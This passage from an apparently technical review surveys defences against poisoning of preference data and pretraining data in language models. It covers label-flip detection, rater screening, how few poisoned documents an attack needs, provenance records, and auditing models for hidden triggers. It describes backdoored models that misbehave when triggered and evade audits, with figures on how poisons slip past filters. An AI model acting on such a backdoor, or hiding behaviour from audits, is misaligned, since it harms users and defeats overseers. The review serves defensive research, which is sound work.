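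As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to find the labels that favoured length, but they had to be chosen for that purpose. Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better response was short. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can't choose the trusted set this way. When Min and colleagues used comparisons from a different dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.62.

They also applied the method to a real preference dataset without adding any errors. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. Among 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. Accidental errors at that rate would hide most attacks. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that flips only 0.3% of the labels. In 100,000 comparisons, that is 300 poisoned labels among roughly 13,000 accidental errors, so even if a detector flagged every wrong label and no correct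 ones, only about 2% of the flagged labels would be poisoned.

Checking the rater instead of each label avoids some of this noise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a reward model to pick pairs with a clear winner and mixes them into the rater's work. In a study with 90 human annotators, these questions distinguished good annotators better than questions that state which answer to choose.

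For example, suppose honest raters get 95% of the clear pairs right, and an attacker flips a fifth of their choices at random. If the defender investigates anyone who gets at least 7 of 50 clear pairs wrong, they will investigate about 96% of such attackers and 1% of honest raters. An attacker who flips labels only on one topic would pass, unless the clear pairs include that topic.

Deleting suspicious pairs can itself cause harm. *RLHFPoison* (2023) removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss to stop an attack that made responses longer. This weakened the attack but also made the model produce more harmful responses.

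Other defences change the training process. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned preferences were hard to detect, but that training the reward model and the language model on separate data made the attack less effective. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training with rule-based rewards, such as an automatic check of the final answer, leaves no outside preference labels to poison. This approach works only for tasks with a reliable rule.

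### When a fixed number of poisons is enough

An attacker may need very few documents to poison pretraining data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data.

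They found the same pattern when fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success.

These poisons are very hard to pick out because they are so rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter that checks ten million documents flags about 100,000 clean ones and at most 250 poisons. At most one flagged document in 400 is a poison, which is too few for human review to be practical. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If its clean documents were as long as the poisons, there were about 155 million of them, and the same filter would flag about 1.5 million.

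Deletion is more practical, because it removes only 1% of the text. The filter also doesn't have to catch every poison. In these experiments 100 poisons were too few, so removing 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker could add more, but would need 2,500 for 250 to survive a filter that catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. A filter can therefore make an attack much harder even if nearly all the text it removes is clean. Souly and colleagues didn't test any filters. Their gibberish would probably be easy to catch by its high perplexity, but other poisons might not be.

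An attack's effect can depend on the share of poisons in a dataset rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack had the same effect with 2,000 poisons in a dataset of 5,000 examples as with 4,000 in 10,000. The datasets in their main tests consisted entirely of poisons. For preference data, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker who adds new pairs must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

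One likely explanation is that ordinary data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to counteract the backdoor, whereas all the clean examples counteract a general change in attitude. If so, adding trusted data works better against the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied than against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did find that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

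### Provenance records

A record of where each example came from can make a weak filter useful. Suppose 1,000 contributors each supply 10,000 of the ten million documents, and one of them supplies all 250 poisons. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 60% flags about 100 documents from each honest contributor, give or take 10, and about 250 from the attacker, who therefore stands out. Without the records, the 150 flagged poisons would be mixed in with about 100,000 false alarms. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the poisons across many accounts. Honest sources can also have very different false-positive rates, as *TraceGuard* found, so a high count justifies investigating a contributor but doesn't prove an attack.

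Records also help after someone notices bad behaviour in a trained model. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to output a tag identifying the source of its response when the user turns on a debug mode. Each dataset has one tag, because a separate tag for each example would require too much computation. Developers can then search or remove the suspect dataset, but the tag doesn't identify the contributor.

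*OriginBlame* (2026) keeps a record for each example, but it tracks only the direct step from the raw data to the final dataset. It also tested unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, and found that the model could retain knowledge from the targeted data. Finding the poisoned examples may therefore not be enough to repair a model that has already learned from them.

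### Auditing the trained model

An audit tests the trained model for bad behaviour, so it can catch poisons that look normal in the data. When Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models direct questions, another model flagged a problem in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing system that questions a model over several steps, showed little difference between the poisoned and clean models. Direct questioning was much less reliable when the model's attitude changed only after a trigger.

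*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to recover hidden triggers from about 800 backdoored models. The defender knows what behaviour to look for but has no training data. The most successful method tries a long list of candidate triggers and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, while three gradient-based search methods never did.

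However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list, together with about 24,000 random tokens. A defender can try every individual token, but not every possible phrase or writing style. Even with this list, testing each candidate on 150 prompts requires about 3.6 million responses.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs no list and repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. This set off a backdoor in 2.16% of rounds on average and gave a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If the rounds were independent, a defender would need about 106 of them for a 90% chance of finding an average backdoor, and that many rounds would have a 16% chance of giving a false alarm on a clean model. The rates varied between models, so some backdoors would take much longer to find.

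The timing of an audit also affects whether it finds a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and followed the backdoor through later training. In one test on a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 1.1% after pretraining, 16.2% after instruction fine-tuning and 12.5% after two further stages, though the final figure ranged from 1.9% to 22.4% across three runs. An audit straight after pretraining could easily have missed this backdoor, even with the right trigger. After each later stage, the models never showed the malicious behaviour on the test's ordinary prompts, so an audit without the trigger would have found nothing.
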